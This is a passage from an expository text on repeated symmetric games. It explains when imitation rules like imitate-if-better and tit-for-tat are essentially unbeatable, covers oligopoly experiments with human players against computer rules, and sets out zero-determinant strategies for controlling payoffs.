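An order of strength guarantees a limit on the imitator's losses, but that limit can be well above the largest gap possible in one round. In the earlier game, top beats middle by 10, middle beats bottom by 10 and top beats bottom by 1. If an imitate-if-better player opens with bottom, the opponent can play middle and win 10. The imitator then copies middle, and the opponent plays top and wins another 10. The imitator copies top and stays there for good, 20 behind.

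An impatient opponent who played top at once would have won only 1. The total of 20 is also the most the theorem's proof allows, since two moves up the list at 10 each make 20. We can add more actions, with gaps of 10 between neighbours and 1 between all other pairs, to get games in which the opponent can gain 30, 40 or any multiple of 10.

We can find an imitator's worst possible loss in any game with an order by working down from the strongest action. An imitator who starts there loses nothing. For each action below it, we take every action that beats it, add the gap between the two to the worst loss from the winning action, and keep the largest total.

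In a potential game, the gaps between actions add up, so moving from a weaker action to a stronger one in several steps gains the same total as moving there in one. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) uses this to give another proof that imitate-if-better is essentially unbeatable in these games. Each of the opponent's wins after the first is against the action that won the time before, which the imitator has since copied. A series of wins is therefore worth exactly as much as one jump from the imitator's first action to the opponent's last winning one.

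The same argument works if one jump is worth more than the separate steps. Imitate-if-better is therefore essentially unbeatable in any finite game with an order in which

D(x, z) ≥ D(x, y) + D(y, z)

whenever x beats y and y beats z. With an exact potential, the two sides are always equal. The next table applies this to Ueda's zero-sum game, whose gaps are 2, 2 and 4, and to the three games without a potential from the previous section.

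| Top over middle | Middle over bottom | Top over bottom | Largest one-round gap | Largest total lead over imitate-if-better | Largest long-run lead per round over tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8/3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10/3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 19/3 |

So tit-for-tat needs the gaps to add up exactly, while imitate-if-better only needs the long jump to be worth at least as much as the steps combined. When the jump is worth less, imitate-if-better's total loss is still bounded, but a patient opponent can win more than one round's gap.

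Ties can have the same effect. In the earlier example, b beats c by 1, c beats a by 1, and a ties with b. An imitate-if-better player who opens with a can lose 1 to c and then 1 to b, a total of 2, although the largest gap is 1. A tit-for-tat player does worse because the opponent can then tie by playing a against b, and the player copies a, which restarts the cycle. In Ueda's zero-sum version, where the winner of a round earns 1 and the loser −1, tit-for-tat averages −2/3 per round against an opponent who repeats this cycle.

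Tullock's contest is a more familiar game in which an opponent gains by raising bids in small steps. Suppose the prize is worth 12 and bids are whole numbers from 1 to 6. The largest one-round gap between the players' payoffs is 4.2, when a bid of 4 meets a bid of 1. Against an imitate-if-better player who opens with 1, an opponent who bids 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn gets ahead by about 3, 1.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, or 5.5 in total. The imitator then bids 6 forever. If the imitator plays tit-for-tat instead, the opponent can drop back to 1, losing about 3.6, and repeat the climb, and so comes out about 2 ahead every six rounds.

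In the game of demanding shares of 10, an opponent of imitate-if-better gains nothing by spreading wins over several rounds. A player wins a round only if both demands can be met, and then leads by the difference between them. Because the imitator copies each winning demand, the differences in a series of wins add up to the opponent's last winning demand minus the imitator's first. That is at most 9 − 1 = 8, which an opponent can also win in one round. With these demands, imitate-if-better is therefore essentially unbeatable, which is a stronger result than the bounded loss that Duersch and colleagues claim for this game.

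Tit-for-tat can lose without limit in the same game. If it opens with 4, the opponent can demand 6, 7 and 4 in turn. The opponent gets 2 more than tit-for-tat in the first round, and neither player gets anything in the next two, when the demands add up to 13 and 11. Tit-for-tat then demands 4 again, so the opponent can repeat the cycle and gain another 2 each time.

### What to do after a tie

An imitate-if-better player keeps the same action after a tie, and Duersch and colleagues warn that their results for games without a potential depend on this. Their example is two firms that sell the same product, with customers buying from the cheaper one.

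Suppose production costs nothing, there is one customer, and each firm can charge 0, 1, 2 or 3. Let the imitator start at 0. If the rival charges 3, neither firm earns anything, because the imitator gives the product away and the rival sells nothing. An imitate-if-better player stays at 0 forever and never falls behind. But an imitator who also copies after ties moves up to 3. The rival can then charge 2 and earn 2, charge 1 and earn 1, and finally charge 0 for another tie. The imitator copies each price in turn, so the rival can repeat the cycle and extend its lead by 3 every four rounds.

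This can't happen in a game with an exact potential, because actions that tie have the same strength, so the imitator loses nothing by switching from one to the other. In the pricing game, a price of 0 ties with prices of 1, 2 and 3, although 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3. The rival can use these ties to lead the imitator back to a weaker action without losing anything.

### Economic games with the stronger guarantee

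Every rule in the wider class of imitation is essentially unbeatable in the economic games whose action strengths we found earlier: quantity competition with linear demand, price competition between similar but not identical products, paying for a public good, working at the pace of the slower partner (the minimum-effort game), searching for a trading partner, and putting effort into a relationship. In each game, the part of the payoff that depends on both actions is the same for both players.

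The same is true of common pools, such as a fishing ground that two people share. With the usual linear decline in returns, crowding lowers each player's payoff by bxy, where b measures how quickly the returns fall. The 2010 version of *Unbeatable Imitation* adds an arms race, in which each country pays for its own weapons and gets a benefit that depends on its lead over the other. The benefit must be a concave function of the lead, and a lead must add exactly as much as an equal deficit takes away. A function with both properties must be linear, so the benefit is a constant times x − y and the game has strengths.

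In the earlier example of two partners choosing efforts from 1 to 7, a partner who plays tit-for-tat can never be more than 1.5 behind in total, however many rounds they play. If two firms choose quantities x and y from 0 to 12 and the margin is 12 − x − y, an imitating firm can never fall more than 36 behind in total, which is what a monopolist would earn in one round.

Models with curved demand usually lack an exact potential, and tit-for-tat is open to a money pump whenever a game lacks one. Imitate-if-better still has a bounded loss in these models if they meet the conditions on aggregative games from the previous section.

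Other simple rules do much worse, even with linear demand. Suppose a firm always chooses the most profitable reply to its rival's last quantity. A rival who knows this can produce 6 in every round. The firm's best reply is 3, which leaves a margin of 3 per unit, so the rival earns 18 and the firm earns 9. The rival's lead grows by 9 every round for as long as they play. Duersch and colleagues point out that rules based on predicting the opponent can fail in this way wherever a player gains an advantage by committing to an action first. They know of no other common learning rule that protects a player as imitation does.

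A player who knew the payoffs wouldn't need to learn, because they could produce 6, the strongest quantity, in every round and never fall behind, even by one round's gap. The advantage of imitation is that it requires little information. A tit-for-tat player needs to know only the opponent's last action, and an imitate-if-better player also needs to know who earned more.

### Copying in rock-paper-scissors

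In rock-paper-scissors, an all-knowing opponent can beat any rule that doesn't randomize by predicting its next action. A copier who randomizes and remembers all past play can do much better. Feldman's *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games* describes such a rule, called copycat, which she developed with Kalai and Tennenholtz. It works in every finite symmetric two-player game, even if the copier never sees a payoff.

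The idea is to make each pairing happen equally often in both directions. If the copier has played rock against paper as many times as paper against rock, those rounds cancel, whatever their payoffs. For each pair of actions i and j, the copier therefore tracks

B(i, j) = (times the copier played j against i) − (times the copier played i against j).

A positive B(i, j) means that playing i against j would reduce an imbalance. Since B(j, i) = −B(i, j), these numbers are the payoffs of a separate symmetric zero-sum game. In any such game, a player can randomize to guarantee at least zero on average. The copier does this in every round, so the expected value of B(i, j) for that round's actions is never negative, whichever action the opponent chooses.

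To see why this keeps the total loss small, add up the squares of all the imbalances. Playing i against a different action j lowers B(i, j) by 1 and raises B(j, i) by 1, which changes the sum of squares by 2 − 4B(i, j). The expected change is therefore at most 2, so after T rounds the expected sum is at most 2T. With n actions there are n² imbalances, and it follows that their sizes add up to at most n√(2T) on average. Each pair appears twice in that sum, so the opponent's expected total lead is at most

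n√(T/2) × the largest one-round gap.

In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, this limit is about 424, or 0.04 per round. An opponent who exploits tit-for-tat or imitate-if-better would be 20,000 ahead. The guarantee is weaker than a bounded loss because the limit grows with the number of rounds, but the average lead per round still goes to zero.

Copycat has to solve a new game in every round, so it is far more complicated than the other copying rules. Duersch and colleagues note that it also faces a less powerful opponent than the other rules do, because nobody can predict exactly what a randomizing player will do next.

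*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extends copycat to games that move between states depending on what the players do. If each state is a symmetric zero-sum game, the copier can keep a separate tally for each one and ignore how the players' actions lead from one state to another. The expected loss again grows with the square root of the number of times they play. Ablin and Cohen also construct an opponent and payoffs that force a loss of this order, so a better proof could not show slower growth.

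## What does an unbeatable imitator earn, and what have experiments shown?

The main objection to imitation is that an imitator can keep level with its opponent and still earn little. In the earlier duopoly, where the margin is 12 − x − y, the imitator is unbeaten if both firms produce 3 and earn 18 each, but also if both produce 6 and earn nothing. As in chicken, the outcome depends largely on what the opponent is trying to achieve.

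### A rival who wants to win and a rival who wants to earn

Suppose an imitate-if-better firm starts by producing 3 and its rival wants to finish ahead. The rival produces 6 and earns 18 while the imitator earns 9, but the rival must then stay at 6 to keep its lead. By taking this one-time lead of 9, the rival gives up the chance for both firms to earn 18 in every round.

A patient rival who wants a high profit plays differently. The imitator copies only quantities closer to 6 than its own, so the rival can move it towards 6 but never away from it. The table gives the rival's best long-run plan.

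| Imitator's first quantity | Rival's quantity in every round | Rival's profit | Imitator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

If the imitator produces 3, the rival could earn 20.25 once by producing 4.5. But the imitator would then copy 4.5, and the rival could earn at most about 14 a round after that. If the imitator produces 5 or 6, the rival's most profitable reply is further from 6 than the imitator's own quantity, so the imitator never copies it. In every row the imitator earns at least 16, the profit in the Nash equilibrium, and its profit is highest in the row where the rival's is lowest.

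Tit-for-tat gives a self-interested rival even more reason to keep its output low. The two firms' long-run average profits are equal, so the rival can raise its own only by raising the imitator's too. Together they can earn at most 36 a round, so the rival can average at most 18, for example by always producing 3.

The objection therefore has most force when the opponent cares about rank, or when the opponent is another imitator.

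### Imitators among profit maximizers

The other reply to the objection is that competition rewards relative success, though economists have long disagreed about this. Armen Alchian suggested in 1950 that firms may end up maximizing relative profits, while Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that the market drives out firms that do not behave as if they maximized their own profits. Burkhard Schipper, who proved the imitation theorems with two coauthors, set out to prove Friedman right, but his *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (2005, published in a journal in 2009) reports that the attempt failed.

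His market contains two kinds of firm with identical costs. Imitators copy the quantity of last round's most profitable firm. Optimizers choose the quantity that is most profitable against what the other firms produced last round. Each firm has only some chance of changing its quantity in any round, and occasionally a firm picks a quantity at random by mistake.

If firms make no mistakes, the market settles only where all imitators produce the same quantity, all optimizers make their best reply, and the imitators earn at least as much as the optimizers. The two kinds earn the same only in the Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly with one firm of each kind, the market can settle with the imitator producing any quantity from 4 up to, but not including, 12, and the optimizer producing half the difference between 12 and that quantity. For example, when the imitator produces 6 and the optimizer 3,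 the imitator earns 18 and the optimizer 9.

With rare mistakes, the market never spends all its time at the Nash equilibrium, so the imitators earn strictly more in the long run. Schipper's theorem requires a condition that holds if each extra unit costs more to produce than the one before. The condition can fail when unit costs are constant, as in the duopoly here.

Imitation works as a commitment. The imitator keeps its quantity because it sees nobody earning more, and the optimizer responds by producing less. Schipper quotes a German proverb that the wiser one gives in. When the imitator produces 6 and the optimizer 3, they earn 18 and 9. The optimizer could catch up by also producing 6, but then both would earn nothing.

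He also considers optimizers who could forecast the imitators' behaviour and imitators with longer memories. Such an optimizer would still face a large quantity and do best by producing less. Imitators with longer memories are a bigger threat to the result, because they might remember that they earned more at a lower quantity and go back to it. Carlos Alós-Ferrer found that a market made up only of such imitators settles somewhere between the Nash and competitive quantities.

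If the more profitable rule spreads, imitators eventually replace the optimizers. This answers the objection on its own terms, but the imitators then lose the firms that were accommodating them.

### A market of imitators

*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1996; published in 1997) studies firms that tend to copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all produce the competitive quantity, at which the price just covers the cost of producing one more unit. In the duopoly, that quantity is 6, the strongest action.

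To see why, suppose two imitators produce the same quantity and one of them makes a mistake.

| Both firms produce | One firm changes to | Its profit | The other's profit | Where copying leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 12 | both at 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 15 | both at 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | both at 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | both at 6 |
| 6 | 7 | −7 | −6 | both at 6 |

A mistaken action spreads only if it is stronger than the action it replaces. One mistake is enough to move the firms to 6 from any other action, but moving them away from 6 takes at least two mistakes close together. As mistakes become rarer, such pairs become rarer still, so the share of time the firms spend at 6 approaches one. As the firms move from 4 to 6, each firm's profit falls from 16 to 10 to 0, even though at every step they copy whichever firm is earning more.

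The argument works in any finite symmetric two-player game with an action that beats every other. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to a wider class of games in which payoffs depend on a player's own action and a total, including common pools and rent-seeking contests.

### Stability in a small population

The strongest quantity is also the stable one in Mark Schaffer's sense, because a firm that produces it never earns less than its rival. The usual theory of evolutionary stability assumes a population so large that one newcomer barely affects the others' average earnings, so the newcomer gains no advantage over the rest by harming an opponent.

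Suppose a population consists of two firms that each produce 4, the Nash equilibrium quantity, and a newcomer who produces 5 replaces one of them. The newcomer earns 15, less than the 16 its predecessor earned, but the remaining firm's profit falls from 16 to 12. The newcomer now earns more than the remaining firm, so the Nash equilibrium isn't stable in Schaffer's sense.

Schaffer also observed that the stable actions are those players would choose in a symmetric equilibrium of the gap game. His idea therefore describes well what selection favours in a small group, but it is a poor guide to what is good for the group.

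### People against computers

Duersch and colleagues got the idea for their theorems from an experiment they had run with Albert Kolb. Peter Duersch, using the German spelling of his name, gives a full account in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (Dürsch 2010).

The researchers recruited 550 people over the internet, and many of them came back, adding a further 500 plays. Each play consisted of 40 rounds against a computer, and the reward was a place on a public high-score list. The players knew how the market worked and that their rival was a program, but not which rule it followed. The game was the duopoly above with every quantity multiplied by 9 and every profit by 81. The Nash quantity was therefore 36, with a profit of 1,296 a round, and the strongest quantity was 54.

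The computers followed one of five rules:

- Best reply chose the most profitable response to the player's last quantity.
- Fictitious play chose the most profitable response to the whole record of the player's past quantities.
- Reinforcement learning favoured quantities close to those that had earned it most so far.
- Trial and error moved its quantity by 4 each round, and turned round when profits fell.
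- Imitate-if-better started at 35, 40 or 45.

All the rules involved some randomness, so that players couldn't easily guess them. Leaving that randomness aside, Dürsch calculates how well a player who knew everything could do against the imitator. A player who wanted the highest profit would earn about 46,400 on average over the 40 rounds, while the computer would earn about 55,100. A player who only wanted to win could get ahead by 361, 196 or 81 in total, depending on the computer's first quantity. Each figure is the difference in strength between 54 and that quantity. By comparison, someone who held 54 against a rival that always gave way and produced 27 would finish 29,160 ahead.

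| Computer's rule | Players' average quantity | Computer's average quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitate-if-better | 46.4 | 48.4 |

On average, players earned more than every computer except the imitator, which earned more than they did. First-time players' median profit against the imitator was less than half their median against best reply, trial and error or fictitious play. None of these players reached the Nash profit against the imitator.

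Some players found very good ways to exploit the other rules. One player repeated the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42 against a computer using the best-reply rule. Producing 108 floods the market, so the computer produces nothing in the next round, and the player then earns good profits for three rounds before flooding the market again. This cycle earns an average of 1,520 a round, compared with 1,458 for always producing 54 and 1,522 for the best possible cycle.

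The imitator was the hardest computer to beat, but fictitious play earned the most. The imitator's profits fell over the rounds, as did the players'. Fictitious play's profit settled above 1,000 a round, although its opponents earned more than it did.

Players did badly against the imitator largely because they produced too much. The best-reply computer responded to large quantities by producing less, but the imitator copied them. In *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the study, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) counted the players who produced at most 30 in each of the first five rounds. Against the imitator, 1% of first-time players and 16% of repeat players did so. Starting low was sensible but came too late, because a computer that starts at 35 or more would not switch to 30.

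A high-score list is a weak incentive, so the researchers also paid 50 people to play in a laboratory. These players produced less, but they also outearned every computer except the imitator. A programming error had made the imitator slightly less aggressive than intended, which if anything helped its opponents.

The bigger limitation is that people treat computers differently. Players in the internet experiment produced over 33% more than the Nash quantity, and those in the laboratory over 17% more. People who faced each other in a similar duopoly experiment produced about 9% less than the Nash quantity. The results are good evidence that a determined opponent cannot exploit an imitator, but they probably exaggerate how far profits would fall if the opponent knew the imitator was a person.

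### Do people copy each other?

Vega-Redondo's result is about markets where everyone imitates. *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997; journal version 1999) tested it with 120 people in Berlin. Four firms shared each market for 40 rounds, with a price of 100 minus total output and a cost of 1 per unit. To match the theory, each firm had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change its quantity in each round after the first. Total output would be 79.2 in the Nash equilibrium and 99 in the competitive outcome.

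The researchers varied what the firms knew, with six markets in each condition.

| Knowledge of demand and costs | Knowledge of rivals | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Total output only | 82.6 |
| Full | Each rival's quantity and profit | 91.6 |
| None | None | 93.6 |
| Partial | Each rival's quantity and profit | 96.4 |
| None | Each rival's quantity and profit | 138.9 |

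The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because firms in both knew the same things about the market. Output was higher where firms could also see who was earning most. The difference is statistically significant, though it comes from twelve markets.

Firms that saw only their own profits had nobody to copy but still produced 93.6, so high output alone is not a sign of imitation. Firms in the last row lost money in almost every round. The researchers suspected that some of them didn't understand the situation, so they added the condition with partial knowledge. The average in that condition is close to the competitive prediction, but it leaves out one market, where a player produced 99 or 100 in 18 of the last 20 rounds.

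Judging by individual choices, fewer people imitated than the totals might suggest. Of the 24 people who knew everything about the market and their rivals, 16 moved significantly towards their best reply and only 6 towards the most profitable firm's quantity. Where people knew nothing about demand or costs, and so couldn't work out a best reply, 18 of 24 moved towards the most profitable firm's quantity. Many also moved towards the average of the other firms' quantities, which none of the imitation theorems assumes. People seem to copy partly because they can't calculate a best reply.

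Participants earned about 25 German marks on average, including a fixed payment, but could have earned about 43 by playing the Nash equilibrium throughout.

In an experiment with three firms, published in 2002, Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Joep Sonnemans tested three kinds of feedback, each meant to encourage a different rule. Copying the most profitable firm should lead to the competitive outcome, copying the firm whose choice would be best for everyone if all firms made it should lead to collusion, and predicting what rivals will do should lead to the Nash equilibrium. The results largely matched these predictions, so what people can see about their rivals affects which rule they follow.

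Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003; final version 2007) found in *Imitation* that people are more likely to copy a more successful action when the payoff difference is larger, whereas an imitate-if-better player copies it however small the difference. Real imitators may therefore stop short of the strongest action, since the last steps towards it bring only a small lead. In the duopoly, for example, 6 beats 5 by only 1.

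*Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (Bigoni and Fort, 2013) recorded which information people chose to look at. Most learning was adaptive, based on how the market had developed. But people who looked up individual rivals' choices tended to copy the most successful rival, which made markets more competitive.

### What happens after 50 rounds

Forty rounds is a short test of a theory about the long run. Friedman, Huck and colleagues extended the game to 1,200 rounds, in markets of two or three firms. Participants saw everyone's quantities and profits but were not told how profits were determined. *From Imitation to Collusion* reports that the price approached the cost of production within 50 rounds, as in the shorter experiments, but that output then slowly fell and the markets became increasingly collusive.

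In the researchers' explanation, firms also copy each other. When a firm raises its output, its rivals soon do the same, so the gain doesn't last. They also match its cuts, whereas a firm using imitate-if-better would copy only the increase. Matching in both directions is closer to tit-for-tat, and it gives each firm a reason to prefer the quantity that is best for all of them.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and confirmed the result for two firms. They also tested markets with four firms, and none became permanently collusive. Even over 1,200 rounds, average output stayed above the Nash quantity.

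## How does the order let one player control payoffs?

In a potential game, tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, makes the two players' long-run average payoffs equal whatever the opponent does. It is therefore a way to control payoffs as well as a defence. Tit-for-tat is one of the zero-determinant strategies, which let one player force a relation between the two averages. If a game has an order of strength, some zero-determinant strategy makes the averages equal, even if tit-for-tat doesn't.

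### Forcing a relation

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can choose numbers α, β and γ, within limits, and force

α × (own average payoff) + β × (opponent's average payoff) + γ = 0.

The player needs to remember only the last round. Even an opponent who knows the strategy and remembers every round can influence the payoffs only in ways that satisfy the equation.

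The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's proof, which uses a determinant, a number calculated from a square table, to express the left-hand side of the relation. One column of the table depends only on the player's strategy, and another contains the payoffs in the relation. If the player makes these two columns equal, the determinant is zero. Later proofs avoid determinants and show more clearly why the strategies work.

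### Comparing a strategy with repetition

We can compare any memory-one strategy with the simplest one, which repeats the player's own last action. For any action a, take

(the probability of playing a next) − (1 if the player has just played a, and 0 otherwise).

A tit-for-tat player who has just cooperated against a defector will defect next with probability 1. Repeating the previous action would mean defecting with probability 0, so the difference for defection is 1. The difference is −1 after the player defects against a cooperator, and 0 after a round in which both players chose the same action.

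Akin's lemma states that the long-run average of this difference is zero for every action. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the result to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, and gives their short proof. Averaged over all possible histories up to round t, the difference equals the probability of playing action a in round t + 1 minus the probability of playing it in round t. When we add these changes over T rounds, all the probabilities cancel except those in rounds 1 and T + 1. The total therefore lies between −1 and 1, so dividing it by T gives an average that approaches zero as T grows.

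A player can switch to an action at most one more time than they switch away from it. The lemma holds against every opponent because the argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about the opponent.

### Giving the actions weights

Now give each action a weight. If we multiply each action's difference by its weight and add the results, we get the expected weight of the player's next action minus the weight of the current one. Suppose the player chooses the probabilities so that, after every possible round,

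expected weight of next action − weight of current action = B,

where B is a quantity that depends on the two actions in that round, such as the opponent's lead. The expected total of B over T rounds is then the expected weight of the player's action in round T + 1 minus the expected weight of the first one. It follows that

|expected total of B| ≤ largest weight − smallest weight.

Ueda proved this bound in 2026. The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the average of B goes to zero. If B is α times the player's payoff plus β times the opponent's plus γ, the player has forced the relation above. A memory-one strategy that forces this relation for some weights, with a B that isn't always zero, is a zero-determinant strategy.

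When B is positive, the player moves to heavier actions on average, and when B is negative, to lighter ones. The weight of the current action therefore reflects, on average, the total of B so far, so the player doesn't need to remember earlier rounds.

Ueda presents the result as removing the assumption that the frequencies of the action profiles converge in the long run. This assumption fails, for example, against the opponent described earlier who cooperates and defects in ever longer blocks. Akin's proof doesn't really need the assumption either, since it bounds the total after any number of rounds. But Akin used that bound only to show that an average goes to zero in the prisoner's dilemma. Ueda's result bounds the total itself, for any number of players and actions and any quantity B.

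### Tit-for-tat and the strengths

In a potential game, the strengths can serve as the weights. If a tit-for-tat player has just played x against y, their next action is y, so the weight changes by f(y) − f(x), which equals the opponent's lead in that round. The table shows this equality in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation has strength 0 and defection has strength 5.

| Player's last action | Opponent's last action | Opponent's lead | Player's next action | Change in weight |
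|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | Cooperate | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | Defect | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −5 | Cooperate | −5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | Defect | 0 |

The average lead is therefore zero in the long run, so tit-for-tat is a fair zero-determinant strategy, meaning that it forces equal payoffs. The range of the strengths equals the largest payoff gap in a single round, so the 2026 bound gives the same limit on the opponent's total lead that makes tit-for-tat essentially unbeatable.

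Ueda also proved the converse, that tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy only in potential games. Suppose it is one, with weights w. Then for every pair of actions

w(y) − w(x) = α p(x, y) + β p(y, x) + γ.

Swapping x and y gives

w(x) − w(y) = α p(y, x) + β p(x, y) + γ.

If we subtract the second equation from the first, γ disappears and we are left with

2[w(y) − w(x)] = (α − β) D(x, y).

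The weights aren't all equal, so α and β must differ, and we can divide by α − β. Every payoff gap is then a difference between two numbers, one for each action. These numbers are strengths, so the game has an exact potential. (Games of identical interest are a trivial exception to the theorem, since they have a potential but no payoff gap to control.)

Adding the two equations shows which relations tit-for-tat can force:

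0 = (α + β)[p(x, y) + p(y, x)] + 2γ.

If the players' combined payoff varies between rounds, this requires β = −α and γ = 0, which means equal payoffs. If the combined payoff is constant, the relation still means equal payoffs, because each player gets half.

Ueda shows that, outside potential games, tit-for-tat cannot force any relation without being a zero-determinant strategy, even if the opponent also uses a memory-one strategy. The earlier game with actions A, B and C, which has an order but no potential, shows why. Suppose the tit-for-tat player starts with the last action in the opponent's sequence.

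| Opponent repeats | Tit-for-tat's average payoff | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 8/3 |
| B, A, C | 8/3 | 0 |

No straight line passes through these three pairs of payoffs, so no linear relation holds against all three opponents.

A player can also force equal payoffs in a potential game by copying with probability q and otherwise repeating their own action. The weight then changes only with probability q, so the weights must be 1/q times the strengths, and their range grows by the same factor. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who copies one time in five could expect to fall as much as 25 behind, compared with 5 for tit-for-tat. Ueda therefore considers a zero-determinant strategy more powerful if its weights have a smaller range. Tit-for-tat has the smallest possible range for equalizing payoffs, because the weight must be able to change by the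 largest gap in a single round.

### Controlling only the opponent's wins

If we again use the strengths as weights for an imitate-if-better player, the weight rises by the opponent's lead when the opponent wins, and stays the same otherwise. The quantity this player controls is therefore

B = the opponent's lead if it is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Its average must be zero and it is never negative, so the share of rounds the opponent wins approaches zero. The rule does not limit the player's own wins in this way, so imitate-if-better can finish far ahead.

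This B isn't a linear combination of the two payoffs, because it excludes some rounds. In 2021 Ueda therefore called imitate-if-better an extended zero-determinant strategy, meaning one that controls average payoffs over only the rounds that meet some condition. The 2026 definition allows B to be any quantity that depends on the actions, so it covers imitate-if-better directly.

### Two actions that make control possible

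A player can control a given B only in some games. When the player uses the heaviest action, the next weight can't be higher, so B can't be positive, whatever the opponent does. Likewise, B can't be negative when the player uses the lightest action. Control therefore requires two different actions, one for which B is never positive and one for which it is never negative.

Ueda proved in 2022 that this is also enough, by constructing a strategy from the two actions. Let W be the largest size that B can have. The action with which B is never positive gets weight W, the one with which it is never negative gets weight −W, and any others get weight 0. After each round, the player moves with probability |B|/W and otherwise stays put:

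- From an action of weight 0, the player moves to the heaviest action if B is positive and to the lightest if B is negative.
- From the heaviest or lightest action, the player moves to an action of weight 0, chosen at random if there are several.

Every move changes the weight by W, so moving with probability |B|/W changes the expected weight by B, as required. The weights have a range of 2W. With only two actions, the player moves directly between them, so a range of W is enough.

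For equal payoffs, B is the opponent's payoff minus the player's. The player then needs one action that never earns less than the opponent's and another that never earns more. In any game with an order of strength, the first and last actions in the order meet these conditions. Rock-paper-scissors has neither kind of action, so it has no zero-determinant strategy that enforces equal payoffs, and it has none for any other relation.

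### Equal payoffs without a potential

In the game with actions A, B and C, the order from strongest to weakest is C, A, B, and the largest gap is 10. Ueda's construction gives C a weight of 10, A a weight of 0 and B a weight of −10. After a round with a gap, the player moves one step down the order if ahead and one step up if behind, with probability equal to the gap divided by 10.

| Player's last action | Opponent's last action | Player's position | Player's move |
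|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 1 ahead | to A with probability 0.1 |
| C | B | 10 ahead | to A for certain |
| A | B | 1 ahead | to B with probability 0.1 |
| A | C | 1 behind | to C with probability 0.1 |
| B | A | 1 behind | to A with probability 0.1 |
| B | C | 10 behind | to A for certain |

An opponent who repeats C, A, B gains 8 every three rounds against tit-for-tat, but can't do so here. In the long run, when this opponent plays C, the player uses A about 91% of the time and B the rest. The opponent gains about 1.8 on average in that round and loses that much over the next two. Both players average about −0.03 a round, so payoffs can be forced to be equal and still be low.

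Since the weights range from −10 to 10, the opponent's expected total lead can never exceed 20, but the actual lead can, because the player randomizes. Suppose the player starts with B and the opponent plays A in every round. The player loses 1 each round until the first move up, which takes ten rounds on average. But about 4% of the time, the player is still using B after thirty rounds and is 30 behind. The strategy doesn't make up for this bad luck later. The average payoffs still become equal because luck averages out over many rounds, but the actual lead has no fixed limit. Tit-for-tat doesn't randomize, so its limit applies to the actual lead whether or not the opponent randomizes.

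The limit of 20 comes from Ueda's general construction, but this game allows a lower limit. Let the weights be 10 for C, 5 for A and 0 for B. After a gap of 10, the player moves directly from B to C or from C to B. After a gap of 1, the player moves one step with probability 1/5. The expected change in weight still equals the opponent's lead, but the range is only 10. No strategy of this kind can have a smaller range, because one round can produce a gap of 10.

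Some games need a weight range of twice the largest gap. In the earlier game where top beats middle by 10, middle beats bottom by 10, and top beats bottom by 1, a player using the middle action can end a round 10 ahead or 10 behind. The weight must be able to fall or rise by 10 from the same starting point, so its range must be at least 20.

Ueda's construction never needs more than that, however many actions the game has. It limits the opponent's expected lead to 20 even in the longer versions of this game, where an imitate-if-better player can fall 30, 40 or more behind. But a player using it cannot get a higher long-run average payoff than the opponent, and has to know the size of each gap as well as who won.

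### Control without an order

Equal-payoff control requires only a strongest action, which never trails, and a weakest action, which never leads. The actions between them may form a cycle. Ueda's example adds two actions to rock-paper-scissors, each of which gives both players zero against every action. Since the added actions never trail or lead, one can serve as the strongest and the other as the weakest, so the theorem applies even though rock, paper and scissors can't be put in order. Such an example requires at least five actions, because a cycle has at least three and can't include the strongest or weakest action.

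In this example, however, the player controls payoffs only by opting out of the game. Because the largest gap is 2, a player following Ueda's construction switches to one of the added actions after the first round that isn't a tie. That action ties with everything, so the player keeps playing it forever.

The example becomes more demanding if one added action beats every other action by 1 and the other loses to every other action by 1. A player using rock, paper or scissors moves to the strong action after losing and to the weak action after winning, with certainty if the payoff gap was 2 and with probability 1/2 if it was 1. After using either added action in a round with a gap, the player returns with probability 1/2 to rock, paper or scissors, chosen at random. The opponent's expected total lead can't exceed 4. Both tit-for-tat and imitate-if-better can lose without limit in this game,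 because an opponent can keep beating an imitator who opens with rock by repeating paper, scissors, rock.

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, show that a player who can also treat random mixtures as actions doesn't need an order. In any finite symmetric two-player game, some mixture earns at least as much as the opponent on average, whatever the opponent does, because the payoff gaps form a symmetric zero-sum game, in which neither player has an advantage. By the same reasoning, some mixture never earns more than the opponent on average. A player who doesn't discount the future can therefore force equal expected payoffs in every such game. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each action a third of the time is enough.

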